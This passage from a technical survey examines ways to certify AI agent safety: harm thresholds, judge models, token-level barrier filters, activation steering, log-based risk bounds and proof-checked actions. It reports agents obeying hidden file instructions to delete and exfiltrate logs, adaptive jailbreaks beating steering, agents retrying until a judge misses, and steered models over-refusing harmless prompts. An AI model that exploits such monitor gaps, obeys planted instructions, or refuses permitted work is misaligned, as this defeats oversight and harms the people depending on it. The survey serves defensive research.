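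A boundary rule is better at catching break-ins than fraud. A fraudster sends ordinary messages to a public address, and the victim agrees to pay. If agreement counts as consent, the fraud violates no boundary. If consent must also be informed and free of manipulation, the gate has to infer from a few emails what the victim understood. An agent can also cause harm without crossing any boundary, for example by buying every ticket to a concert to resell them.

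The most direct approach is to measure harm and keep it below a threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues define harm in terms of cause and effect. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility representing what is normal there. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

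Suppose the booking agent stops halfway through moving the database, leaving a utility of 0.2 when finishing the move would have given 0.9. If the default is a working service with a utility of 0.8, stopping caused harm. If the service had already broken down before the agent arrived, the default is 0.2 and stopping caused no harm. So whether a safe stop is actually safe can depend on which default the engineer chooses. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as a starting point and acknowledge that applying it in a complex world model would be very difficult.

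In practice the engineer would have to measure a proxy, such as the number of customer complaints, which an agent can reduce by making the complaint form hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law. A proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it when a system optimizes for the proxy, so a system that plans well needs a very accurate specification. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has less reason to keep optimizing. A threshold is one such specification, since an agent gains nothing by going further below it. But the gate blocks only the harmful actions that the proxy counts, so an agent trying to finish its task may turn to harmful actions that the proxy misses.

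One could avoid measuring harm by imposing a condition far stricter than safety requires. Dalrymple and colleagues mention one such condition, that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. An agent whose job is to pay invoices can't meet this condition.

### How formal the specification can be

Each of these ideas can be expressed as anything from a sentence in a prompt to a formula. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide if successfully implemented. The examples for the invoice agent show how the requirements become more demanding at higher levels.

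| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company relies on the model's training |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate safety by intuition | Staff read transcripts and rate them |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | A second model checks the rule "do not mislead suppliers" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Payments never exceed the total of approved invoices |
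| 4 | Formal logic with learned components for human concepts | No email that a classifier marks as personal data leaves the company |
| 5 | AI-written parts, all of which humans audit | Lawyers check each part of an AI-written definition of personal data |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm to any customer or supplier |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The same specification would serve every agent |

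Spending caps are at level 3, and a full definition of harm or consent would be at level 6. The engineer can sometimes stay at level 3 by stating the rule for the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can formalize safety for a self-driving car even though they cannot formalize correct object classification. Similarly, a company cannot write a formula for an honest reply to a supplier, but it can require that no money goes to a new account until an employee has confirmed the account by phone.

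### Rules that need a judge

Suppose the company wants to enforce the level 4 rule that no email containing personal data goes to an outsider. A program can check whether the recipient is an outsider, but deciding whether the email contains personal data takes judgement. For example, the phrase "the manager who was off sick in May" identifies someone if only one manager was. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about "harm", which they call a vague predicate because people disagree about borderline cases. The gate therefore has to ask a judge, which may be a person or another model.

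With such a judge, the engineer can still prove that the agent never sends an outsider an email that the judge has marked. To conclude that it never sends personal data, the engineer also needs to know how often the judge is wrong. If the judge independently misses 1% of violations, the chance that at least one of 200 attempted violations gets through is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. Even an agent with no malicious intent would make 200 attempts if it wrote 10,000 emails to outsiders and 2% of them contained personal data.

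The 87% would fall to 1% only if the judge missed no more than about one violation in 20,000. Confirming a miss rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing the judge on about 60,000 violations and having it catch every one.

Adding a second judge helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the failure rates of independent components multiply, so two judges that each miss 1% of violations would together miss one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts gets past both judges would then be 2%. But two language models trained on similar text probably share some blind spots. If the second judge misses half of the violations the first one misses, that chance is 63%.

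Even a single judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that never detects personal data in spreadsheets will let all of it through if the agent works with spreadsheets. An agent that rewrites each blocked email until one passes will also tend to find such gaps.

The gate can limit these retries by counting them. If the agent must stop permanently after ten blocked emails, and the judge's misses are independent, the chance that any violation gets through is at most 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, however long the agent runs. But a judge also blocks some innocent emails. If it blocks 1% of them, an agent that never attempts a violation will reach the limit after about 1,000 emails, and the company's invoices will go unpaid until someone restarts the agent.

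## Using the model's text or internal activations as the state

A judge that reads finished emails can only pass or block them. Several research groups instead apply the judge while the model is still writing, and treat the writing process as the system to keep safe. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is either the text so far or the activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes from that text. The safe set contains every state that a classifier, such as a toxicity detector, scores as acceptable. The control input changes the next token, either directly or by editing the activations.

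This approach is attractive because developers know the system's dynamics better than most engineers know theirs. They run the network, so they can compute the exact probability of every possible next token from the text so far.

### Filtering one token at a time

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, gave an early version. Let h(x) be the classifier's score for the text x, with positive scores counting as acceptable, and let x⁺ be the text after one more token. Their filter allows the token only if

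h(x⁺) − h(x) ≥ −α h(x), which is the same as h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α) h(x).

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how fast the score may fall. At α = 0 the score cannot fall, and at α = 1 the filter blocks only tokens that would make the score negative. The filter sets the probability of each blocked token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the invoice agent is writing to a supplier and has written "Thank you for writing. Your invoice is" so far. A friendliness classifier scores this text at 0.5, and the model is choosing the next word from five options. The last three columns show each word's probability after filtering.

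| Next word | Model's probability | Score with this word | α = 0.3 (needs 0.35) | α = 0.8 (needs 0.10) | α = 1 (needs 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pending | 40% | 0.30 | blocked | 67% | 47% |
| late | 25% | 0.05 | blocked | blocked | 29% |
| approved | 15% | 0.60 | 75% | 25% | 18% |
| wrong | 15% | −0.40 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| correct | 5% | 0.55 | 25% | 8% | 6% |

After k tokens, the score is at least (1 − α)^k times its starting value, so it can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative, and the text stays in the safe set. The proof needs no estimate of the dynamics, because the filter scores the exact text that each token would produce. But in the strictest column, the filter raises the probability of "approved" from 15% to 75%, whether or not anyone has approved the invoice.

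The guarantee assumes that the starting text has a score of at least zero and that an allowed token exists at every step. Miyaoka and Inoue build the second assumption into their definition of a control barrier function but do not prove that any classifier satisfies it. Their algorithm checks tokens from most to least probable until it finds 30 allowed ones, and it has no fallback if the vocabulary contains fewer.

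In the experiment, Llama 3 8B generated 100 continuations, each up to 30 tokens long, of a sentence that predicts a fine research career for the reader and breaks off at "but". The score was the probability of positive sentiment minus the larger of the probabilities of neutral and negative sentiment, as estimated by the sentiment classifier RoBERTa. The filter rejected an average of 210 candidate tokens per continuation at α = 1, 138 at α = 0.8 and 162 at α = 0.3. It rejected the most at α = 1, the loosest setting, because it let the text drift to the edge of the safe set, where many candidate tokens would have taken the text outside.

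Some continuations turned negative without the filter. The classifier scored every filtered text as positive, including one from the loosest setting that few readers would call encouraging, which ended "The world is too great and your work is too tiny."

The method is also slow. At α = 0.3, a full 30-token continuation takes about 1,060 classifier runs, counting both allowed and rejected candidates. The method's main practical advantage is that it leaves the language model unchanged. A later version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), emphasizes that developers can add the filter without retraining and can use an existing evaluation model to provide the score. *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions* (Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka) uses the same filter to keep a chatbot on topic.

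### Whether an allowed choice exists

In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) address the assumption that CBF-LLM leaves unproved. They model the network in continuous time, with the tokens as the state, and control only the first token. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes this as adding a one-token prefix to every prompt and steering the prefix. According to the survey, their main result is that, under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a control barrier function for almost every choice of the network's weights, meaning that some way of steering the prefix satisfies the barrier condition.

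A real network computes in a finite number of steps, so the result applies to it only as far as the continuous model is a good approximation. The theorem also covers any function that meets its assumptions, so it would hold equally well for a toxicity classifier that is badly wrong.

In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that these filters let a text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, which leaves little room for modelling errors. Their filter keeps the text a minimum distance from the threshold. The proof requires the starting text to be far enough from the threshold already. It also requires, roughly, that the control can push the activations in every relevant direction and that the classifier's score responds to the push. They tested the filter in simulations on a small transformer, the type of network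 behind current language models.

### BarrierSteer

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) edit the activations instead of filtering tokens. They learn the safe set from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and of attacks designed to make models comply. For each model, they collected responses to 320 harmful requests under nine attacks, and a classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe. They recorded the activation vector at layer 20 for every token, about 2.75 million vectors per model. Each vector gets the label of its whole response, so the harmless opening words of an unsafe response are also labelled unsafe.

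Next they trained four small neural networks that each map an activation vector z to a score b(z). Training penalizes every negative score for a safe vector. It penalizes an unsafe vector unless at least one of its scores is clearly below zero. The learned safe set therefore contains the vectors for which all four scores are at least zero.

While the model writes, a program computes the scores at each token and changes nothing if none is negative. Otherwise it takes the movement since the previous token, u₀ = zₜ − zₜ₋₁, and finds the closest movement u that satisfies

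∇b(zₜ)·u + α b(zₜ) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the first term estimates how much the movement u would change the score. With one constraint, the solution is

u = u₀ + max(0, −α b(zₜ) − ∇b(zₜ)·u₀) ∇b(zₜ) / ‖∇b(zₜ)‖².

The program replaces zₜ with zₜ₋₁ + u, and the model continues from there.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the score changes in proportion to the movement. If the score would fall from 0.3 to −0.2 without correction, the condition requires it to rise by at least 0.02 instead, and the corrected vector scores 0.32. But if the score would rise from −0.5 to −0.2 without correction, that rise of 0.3 already satisfies the condition. The program therefore makes no correction, and the model generates its next token from a vector outside the safe set.

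To combine several constraints, Tran and colleagues merge the scores b₁, …, b_K into one:

B(z) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(z)) + … + e^(−κb_K(z))).

B is never higher than the lowest score, so if B is at least zero, every constraint holds. A large κ keeps B close to the lowest score. With scores of 0.3 and 0.1, B is about 0.1 at κ = 100 but −0.5 at κ = 1, where the merged constraint would reject a vector that both original constraints accept. Merging 60 constraints cut steering time from 275 to about 9 milliseconds per token.

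In another experiment, on the model Qwen2-1.5B, they trained 14 barriers for separate kinds of harm, such as fraud and violence, and merged them into a single barrier, B. The share of harmful responses fell from about 23% to 0.9%, compared with 2.9% for barriers with straight boundaries. They set κ to 0.01, which makes B about 264 lower than the individual scores when all 14 are equal. B is therefore negative almost everywhere unless the scores are very large, so it serves more to direct a strong push than to mark out a safe set.

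The theorem assumes that the scores are continuously differentiable, that the activations change smoothly within a step, and that the straight-line estimate from the last two tokens describes this change well. A vector inside the merged safe set then stays there locally, and if the vector is outside, its violation shrinks exponentially. Tran and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the vector stays inside at all times, but they now say that they offer no worst-case guarantee and that a single correction may leave the vector outside the set.

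The straight-line assumption is strong, because the next activation vector depends on which token the model picks and on all the earlier tokens, so it can change abruptly. The exact dynamics are available on the developer's own machine, but the proof replaces them with a simpler local approximation.

### How well the steering worked

Tran and colleagues tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024 on 80 harmful requests kept out of training. They ran nine static attacks, ranging from plain requests and human-written jailbreaks to automated searches for prompts that work, and an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts while the steering is active. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to measure how much ability the model keeps. The steering strength α was 0.1 for the first three models in the table and 0.01 for Qwen2.

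| Model | Static attacks that succeed, unsteered → steered | Adaptive attacks that succeed, steered | GSM8K score, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 53.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 19.6% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 1.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 24.8% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

This is a large improvement against static attacks, and it slows the model only modestly. Answering one set of requests on Qwen2 took 39 seconds instead of 35. The direction of the correction matters, because when the researchers used the same barriers on Gemma only to decide when to apply a fixed correction, at least 12.5% of the attacks still succeeded. The halved mathematics score on Qwen2 is harder to interpret, because other methods that edit activations cause a similar drop on that model.

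A result of 0.0% guarantees little, because the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. Tran and colleagues report that steering does make this attack less successful than it is on the unprotected models. Stronger steering did not fix the problem on Gemma, where the attack's success rate stayed between 53% and 73% at every strength from 0.01 to 1. On Qwen2, the rate fell to about 3% at the strongest setting, but the model then refused 77% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 29% at the weakest setting.

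Success rates also varied widely between training runs, which the averages obscure. On Ministral, the AutoDAN attack succeeded 6.5% of the time on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points. Five success rates can have that average and standard deviation only if four are zero and the fifth is 32.5%. So one of the five runs produced a barrier that failed against AutoDAN about a third of the time, and the theorem applies to that barrier as much as to the other four.

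### What the score leaves out

The same HarmBench classifier labelled the training responses and judged the final results. If it misses some kind of harmful answer, the barrier learns to treat that kind as safe, and the test counts those answers as successes. Another limitation, which Tran and colleagues acknowledge, is that later layers may still turn a vector that looks safe at layer 20 into harmful text.

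With an agent, the dynamics are also known only while the model is writing. The next email or tool result enters the text without passing through the filter. If an angry supplier's reply lowers the CBF-LLM score to −0.4, the text is outside the safe set whatever the agent wrote. At α = 0.3, the condition then forces the score up to at least −0.011 within ten tokens, but it never requires the score to reach zero. A guarantee for a whole conversation would need limits on what other people may write.

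Even if the classifier labeled every text correctly, the agent could still cause harm. Suppose the invoice agent receives a polite email with new bank details for a supplier. It makes one tool call to update the account number in the company's records and a second to pay the supplier's outstanding invoice of $18,000 to the account on file. Both calls are routine and contain nothing toxic for the classifier to flag. If the email came from a fraudster, the two calls send him $18,000, though they would have paid the real supplier if made in the opposite order.

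A classifier trained to flag this sequence would often flag legitimate payments, because most changes of bank details are genuine. A genuine email and a fraudulent one can be identical word for word. The activations are then identical too, since the network computes them from the text. Any score based on the text or the activations must therefore be the same in both cases, although only one of them ends in a loss. The classifier may also miss the sequence if one agent updates the account on Monday and another pays the invoice on Friday, because neither transcript contains both calls.

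These filters need not be the only defence. Tran and colleagues present BarrierSteer as an additional layer and warn that low attack rates can create a false sense of security. A text score measures harm much more closely when the harm lies in the words themselves, as with insults to a customer or instructions for making a weapon.

A filter can also reduce the number of violations that reach a later check. If steering prevents 97% of the 200 violations in the earlier example, only six reach the judge, which misses 1%, and the chance that at least one gets through falls from 87% to 6%. As with a second judge, the gain is smaller if the filter and the judge tend to miss the same violations, which is likely if a company trains the filter on the judge's labels.

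Neither layer helps with the payment to the fraudster, because both use only the text. The company still needs the rule about confirming new accounts by phone.

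## Using yes-or-no facts about the software environment as the state

A gate can enforce the rule about phoning suppliers if its state records whether someone has made the call. Baheri and Wei build their certificate from yes-or-no facts like this one. Their gate's decisions depend only on these facts and the type of tool call the agent proposes, not on the wording of the agent's text. They use ordinary logs to calculate an upper limit on the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during a task of T calls. The limit holds for any agent behind the gate.

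### The model and its four assumptions

An engineer chooses the facts, and a program works out from the transcript which of them are currently true. The engineer also draws up a fixed list of tool-call types. These can be more specific than the tool names, so that paying a confirmed account and paying any other account are different types. One type, HALT, ends the task and hands it to a person. The gate is a table of the types permitted for each combination of true and false values, and it always permits HALT.

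The certificate rests on four assumptions:

- The Markov condition holds for the chosen facts and call types.
- Harm is irreversible. Once the system is in a failure state, it stays there, so the risk of being in one after T calls equals the risk of ever reaching one.
- HALT is a safe stop that works from every state where harm has not yet occurred.
- The probabilities do not depend on which agent makes the call.

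The last assumption is reasonable for a file system, which deletes a file in the same way for every caller, but much less reasonable for people. If the call type is "send an email", a polite reminder from one model and a threat from another count as the same action, although a supplier will react to them differently. The engineer would have to include every relevant feature of the email in the call type or the facts. Baheri and Wei exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity.

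### From logs to a worst case

The logs record the state before each call, the type of call and the state after it. For each pair of state and call type, they show how often each next state on the engineer's list followed. Because these frequencies come from limited data, Baheri and Wei consider every probability distribution close to them. They measure closeness by adding up the differences between the probabilities of each outcome, and they allow a total difference of at most

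β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2^k − 2) × R / δ ) ).

Here n is the number of logged calls that count towards the estimate, k is the number of outcomes on the engineer's list, R is the number of pairs with an uncertain outcome, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the resulting sets does not contain the true probabilities. With two possible outcomes, 20 pairs and a δ of 5%, reducing β to 0.04 takes about 8,400 logged calls of one type from one state.

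The formula requires n to be fixed in advance, but in real logs the number of calls depends on how earlier calls turned out. For example, an agent might give up on a tool the first time it fails. Baheri and Wei therefore choose n for each pair before looking at the logs, use exactly the first n calls and discard the rest. If the logs contain fewer than n calls, the method allows any probabilities over the listed outcomes. An untried call is then treated as certain to cause harm if harm is one of its listed outcomes.

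Suppose that 1% of the logged calls of some type caused harm and that β is 0.04. Raising the probability of harm by 0.02 also lowers the probability of no harm by 0.02, and the two changes together use up the allowance of 0.04. The worst-case probability of harm is therefore 0.03 per call. If the agent can repeat the call ten times, the worst-case risk of at least one harmful call is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%, compared with 9.6% at the logged frequency.

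The method's worst-case estimate is much higher than necessary when harm is rare, which is the case that matters most. If all 8,400 logged calls had been harmless, the worst-case probability of harm would still be 2% per call and 18% over ten calls. A standard binomial limit at the same confidence would be 0.07% per call and 0.7% over ten.

When calls lead from one state to another, the calculation works backwards from the end of the task. Let V_k(s) be the worst-case probability of harm from state s with k calls left. V₀ is 1 in the failure states and 0 everywhere else. For more calls,

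V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a, and over distributions q in the confidence set for (s, a), of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′).

V_k stays at 1 in the failure states and at 0 after HALT. For the repeatable call, V₁ is 0.03, V₂ is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.059, and V₁₀ is 0.26.

The bound doesn't depend on the agent because it uses the maximum risk over permitted calls. However a language model chooses its next call, the average risk over those calls cannot exceed the maximum. With confidence 1 − δ, the risk is therefore at most V_T of the starting state for every agent that the gate controls, so a company can replace its model without recalculating the bound. If δ is 5%, there is up to a 5% chance that the logs were unrepresentative and the true risk exceeds the certified 26%.

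The engineer can use the same logs to design the gate, because the confidence sets do not depend on which calls the gate permits. Baheri and Wei's program starts by permitting every call, then removes one permission at a time until V_T is within the risk budget, giving priority to removing calls that a normal agent seldom needs. The program can always meet the budget because a gate that permits only HALT has no risk, though such a gate also prevents the agent from doing any work.

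The calculation that turned 1% into 3% also explains why a departure of up to η from the Markov condition adds Tη/2 to the risk bound. Widening the confidence set by η lets at most η/2 of probability move from harmless to harmful outcomes at each of the T calls. With η at 0.02, the worst case for the repeatable call rises from 3% to 4%, and the risk over ten calls rises from 26% to 34%. The general formula gives an upper bound of 36%.

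### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells, where they knew the true probabilities. An agent has 16 moves to cross from one corner to the other without entering the nine cells in the middle, and 16% of its moves slip. From 12,000 logged runs, the program built a gate with a certified risk of 7.2%, while the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. In 200 further trials with fresh logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified one. The gate was cautious and forbade about half of all moves, twice as many as it would have if the method could use every logged call.

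The second environment is a simulated file system. The state consists of four yes-or-no facts: whether the agent is in the protected production directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has made a destructive call. The agent's task is to get confirmation and then write to production. It can cause harm by giving itself write access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that did neither.

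One baseline treated the logged frequencies as the exact probabilities. Harm never appeared in the logs, so this baseline certified a risk of zero and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent caused harm every time. A certificate that covered only the scripted agent failed in the same way as soon as another agent took over. Baheri and Wei's gate prevented the adversary from doing any harm while forbidding only about four of the 96 pairs of state and call type.

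They then tested the same gate, unadjusted, on seven agents: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each model at two randomness settings. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the gate, the share of runs that ended in harm ranged from 0% to 84.7% across the agents. With it, none of the 1,050 runs ended in harm, which gives an upper bound of 0.29% on the average rate of harm at 95% confidence.

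The gate did not stop these agents from working. The largest model, in its less random setting, obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked runs without the gate. The gate blocked its deletions and left its success rate at 55.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. Gates do not always help. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle transactions, though they caution that it is a single study. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, and the agents found other unsafe routes.

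The certified risk in the file system was also zero, which must be due to the engineer's lists of outcomes. According to those lists, no sequence of permitted calls led to harm once the gate had removed about four pairs. The logged frequencies cannot explain the zero, because with 4,000 calls counted per pair, β is about 0.06, and a permitted call with harm on its list would add roughly three percentage points to the certified risk. Baheri and Wei wrote both the lists and the simulation, so the 1,050 harmless runs mainly confirm that the gate works as designed.

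In a real file system, an engineer would have to know and list every effect of every call. Suppose an agent's permitted "write" changes a script that the server runs at midnight, and the script then deletes the customer database. The certificate covers the deletion only if the list of effects for "write" includes it. A more capable agent doesn't make the theorem false, but it is more likely to find an effect the engineer left out.

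### What the Markov test can detect

Baheri and Wei use a statistical test to check whether the next state still depends on the previous one when the current state and call type are held fixed. In the file system, the test flagged none of the 15 pairs with enough data. After they deleted the confirmation fact, it flagged four of seven.

That is a success, but the test is too coarse to justify adding only a small amount to the bound. With the confirmation fact included, the largest measured difference was 0.08, and chance alone can produce differences of up to about 0.20. A true departure of 0.20 would add 100 percentage points to the bound over ten calls, so the facts can pass the test even when the certificate is worthless. The measured departure also depends on how much history the test considers. Without the confirmation fact, it rose from 0.18 to 0.63 when the researchers also accounted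 for the previous action, while the number of flagged pairs fell from four to two.

The test can only compare histories that occur in the logs. In the earlier example of the website agent, all 1,000 logged writes had an engineer's approval. The test would not detect a problem with a state that omits approval, because there are no unapproved writes to compare. If the engineer adds a fact because of a failed test, the certificate needs new logs, since the old ones influenced the choice of facts.

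### The bound as a supermartingale

V_T comes from a backward calculation, but it also yields a supermartingale certificate like the one for the security alerts. The only difference is that the function depends on the time as well as the state. After t calls, let

B_t(s) = V_{T−t}(s).

This is never negative, and it equals 1 in every failure state. Suppose the confidence sets contain the true probabilities P. For any permitted call a, the expected value of B after the call is

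Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{T−t−1}(s′) ≤ V_{T−t}(s) = B_t(s),

because V_{T−t}(s) is the maximum over all permitted calls and all distributions in the sets, including P. Averaging over the agent's choices does not change the inequality. By Ville's inequality, the probability that B reaches 1 within T calls is at most its starting value, which is V_T again.

In the ten-call example, B starts at 26.3%. If the first call causes harm, B rises to 1. Otherwise it falls to 24.0%, the risk for the remaining nine calls. In the worst case, the expected value of B after the first call is 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.240, which equals the starting 26.3%. B falls after a harmless call only because fewer calls remain.

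With a risk budget of 10%, a gate whose state contains only yes-or-no facts must forbid the call altogether, since ten calls would carry a risk of 26%. If the state also counts these calls, the gate can permit three of them, with a total risk of 8.7%.

### Why the certificate needs an end date

For an agent that runs indefinitely, B can no longer depend on the number of calls left. Suppose a call causes harm with probability p and otherwise leaves the state as it was. The expected value of B after the call must not exceed B, so

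p × 1 + (1 − p) × B ≤ B,

which requires B to be at least 1 for any p above zero. The certificate then permits a 100% risk of harm from that state. The same happens if the agent needs several calls to get back to where it started.

The bound can stay below 1 if the environment sometimes ends the task. If each call also has a probability q of ending the task harmlessly, B only has to be at least p/(p + q), which is 10% when p is 3% and q is 27%. Giving the agent a HALT action does not lower the bound, because the bound covers every agent, including one that never chooses to halt.

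More logs cannot solve the problem either. If harm is on the list of outcomes, any valid statistical limit on p from a finite number of calls is above zero. A larger log makes the certificate useful for longer, but not indefinitely. To keep the bound below 1 in a state, the gate must forbid every call that can be repeated endlessly and might cause harm, even if a million logged calls were harmless. It must also forbid calls that might lead to harm through later permitted calls.

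The remaining calls are harmless according to the engineer's lists, so the certificate no longer depends on the logged frequencies. It becomes the deletion test from the shopping basket example. The gate in the simulated file system seems to meet this standard because its result of zero comes from the lists, and that result would then hold for any number of calls. The gate on the grid permits moves that can slip into the forbidden cells, so its 7.2% would rise towards 100% if an agent could keep making those moves.

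A company can't certify indefinitely that the agent answering its email is safe. Any email might reveal something confidential, so an accurate list of possible outcomes for "send an email" includes harm, and the gate would have to block every email. The company can only certify a limited number of emails at a time.

### Other sources for the dynamics

Baheri and Wei get the possible outcomes from an engineer and estimate their probabilities from logs. ProbGuard, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, instead learns the behaviour of the agent and its environment together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) treats each tool's effect as known and only its failures as uncertain. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) requires a model that gives the exact result of every action, and uses a proof checker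 to verify that each action follows the rules.

| Method | What it assumes about the dynamics | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome lists and logged frequencies | The lists are complete, and the probabilities are the same for every agent | Any agent behind the gate, for T calls |
| Learned Markov chain | The agent and its environment go on behaving as they did in the logs | A prediction for the agent that produced the logs |
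| Known effects with uncertain failures | The rules for each tool are correct, and attackers cannot change its failure rate | The actions so far and the one the agent proposes |
| Checked pre- and postconditions | A program computes the exact next state | Every action that passes the checks |

### Learning the agent's habits

ProbGuard uses the current facts to estimate the probability that the rest of the run will be safe, and it intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold. To avoid treating unseen dangers as impossible, it adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the engineer considers possible. If a state has two possible successors, one safe and one unsafe, and all 20 logged visits led to the safe one, ProbGuard estimates the probability of reaching the unsafe one as 1/22, or 4.5%. This avoids the mistake of the baseline that certified zero risk. But adding exactly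 one observation is a convention, and the true probability may be higher.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that uses GPT-4o-mini. Without monitoring, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the predicted chance of safety fell below 90% cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard instead added a warning to the agent's prompt, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks.

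The warning is more practical, but it cannot support a certificate because the agent can ignore it. The warning also changes how the agent behaves. The learned chain describes an agent that received no warnings, so its predictions may be wrong for the rest of the run.

ProbGuard also predicts violations for a driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 70%, it gave its longest warning, 38.7 seconds before a collision, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead.

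### Failures that may happen together

Solko-Breslin and colleagues track how sensitive data moves from file to file. Suppose an agent runs a redaction tool on file A to remove sensitive data, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outsider. A detector gives a 90% probability that A contains sensitive data and a 20% probability that B does. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

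If these events are independent, the probability that sensitive data from A remains is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the probability that the merged file is sensitive is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. But the tool might fail only on files that contain sensitive data, which raises the 9% to 10%. These failures might also occur only when B is clean, and then the two risks add up to 30%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use this worst case. A gate that blocks risks of 30% or more would stop the email if it used the worst case, but would let it through if it assumed independence.

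The gap can be much larger. When the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, the failure rate would be 1% if the runs failed independently. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true rate may still be 10%.

The time needed to compute the exact worst case doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts, and they prove that it never underestimates the risk. On recorded runs from a benchmark of terminal commands, it flagged every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit. A simulation that assumed independence flagged only 60% to 70% of them. They generated the probabilities for these runs at random and compared each method with the exact worst case for those probabilities, so the experiment tests the approximation but gives little evidence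 of how often real data would leak.

When the risks aren't assumed to be independent, the worst-case total grows quickly. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of containing sensitive data, the worst-case chance that the result contains sensitive data is 100%, compared with 64% under independence. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 100% on long tasks even if every individual risk is small, and that agents often write their own scripts, whose effects nobody can model in advance.

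They assume that an attacker can influence what the agent does but cannot change how often the tools fail. This is harder to defend, because someone who knows that the detector misses personal data in spreadsheets can ask the agent for a spreadsheet. The detector's average failure rate then can't be used to estimate the risk.

### Proofs attached to actions

Koomullil gives each action a precondition and a postcondition. For a payment by the invoice agent, the precondition might be that an employee has confirmed the account by phone, and the postcondition that the balance has fallen by exactly the invoice amount. Lean, a proof checker, verifies both conditions and that each action starts in the state where the previous one ended. If every postcondition implies that the system is still in the safe set, this chain of proofs is an invariance certificate for the actions taken.

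The proof needs no unproved assumptions, but the model behind it makes the strong assumption that the current state and the action determine a single next state. This excludes cases where a colleague edits a file at the same moment or a bank rejects a transfer. Koomullil only sketches how to extend the method to such cases. Checking a postcondition after a payment has gone out is also too late to prevent a loss, so for irreversible actions the precondition has to prevent it.

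In a small test with an agent that uses GPT-5, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe file operations into the runs, because the model had refused to follow malicious instructions in a preliminary check. The gate blocked 12 of them (67%), well short of the 95% target, while a simple list of forbidden commands blocked five. Koomullil points out that five of the six operations the gate let through were deletions within a permitted limit of five, and that it blocked the sixth deletion. The other operation it let through moved a recently changed file, which the rules should have forbidden but did not mention. Every action the gate allowed satisfied the rules, so the proof was still valid.

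*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean to check the proofs earlier, when the company writes its policy. Fast compiled rules then compare each call with a snapshot of the company's systems and a record of earlier events. Text that a tool returns does not count as evidence, so a claim in an email that the manager has approved a payment has no effect.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) comes closest to an invariance certificate. The agent must attach to each tool call a proof that the call preserves the safety constraints. The proof has to cover every outcome the tool model allows and every state compatible with the available information. The guarantee holds for any number of calls and any strategy because it depends on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. If the agent cannot find a proof, it may have to leave the task unfinished, but the constraints still hold.

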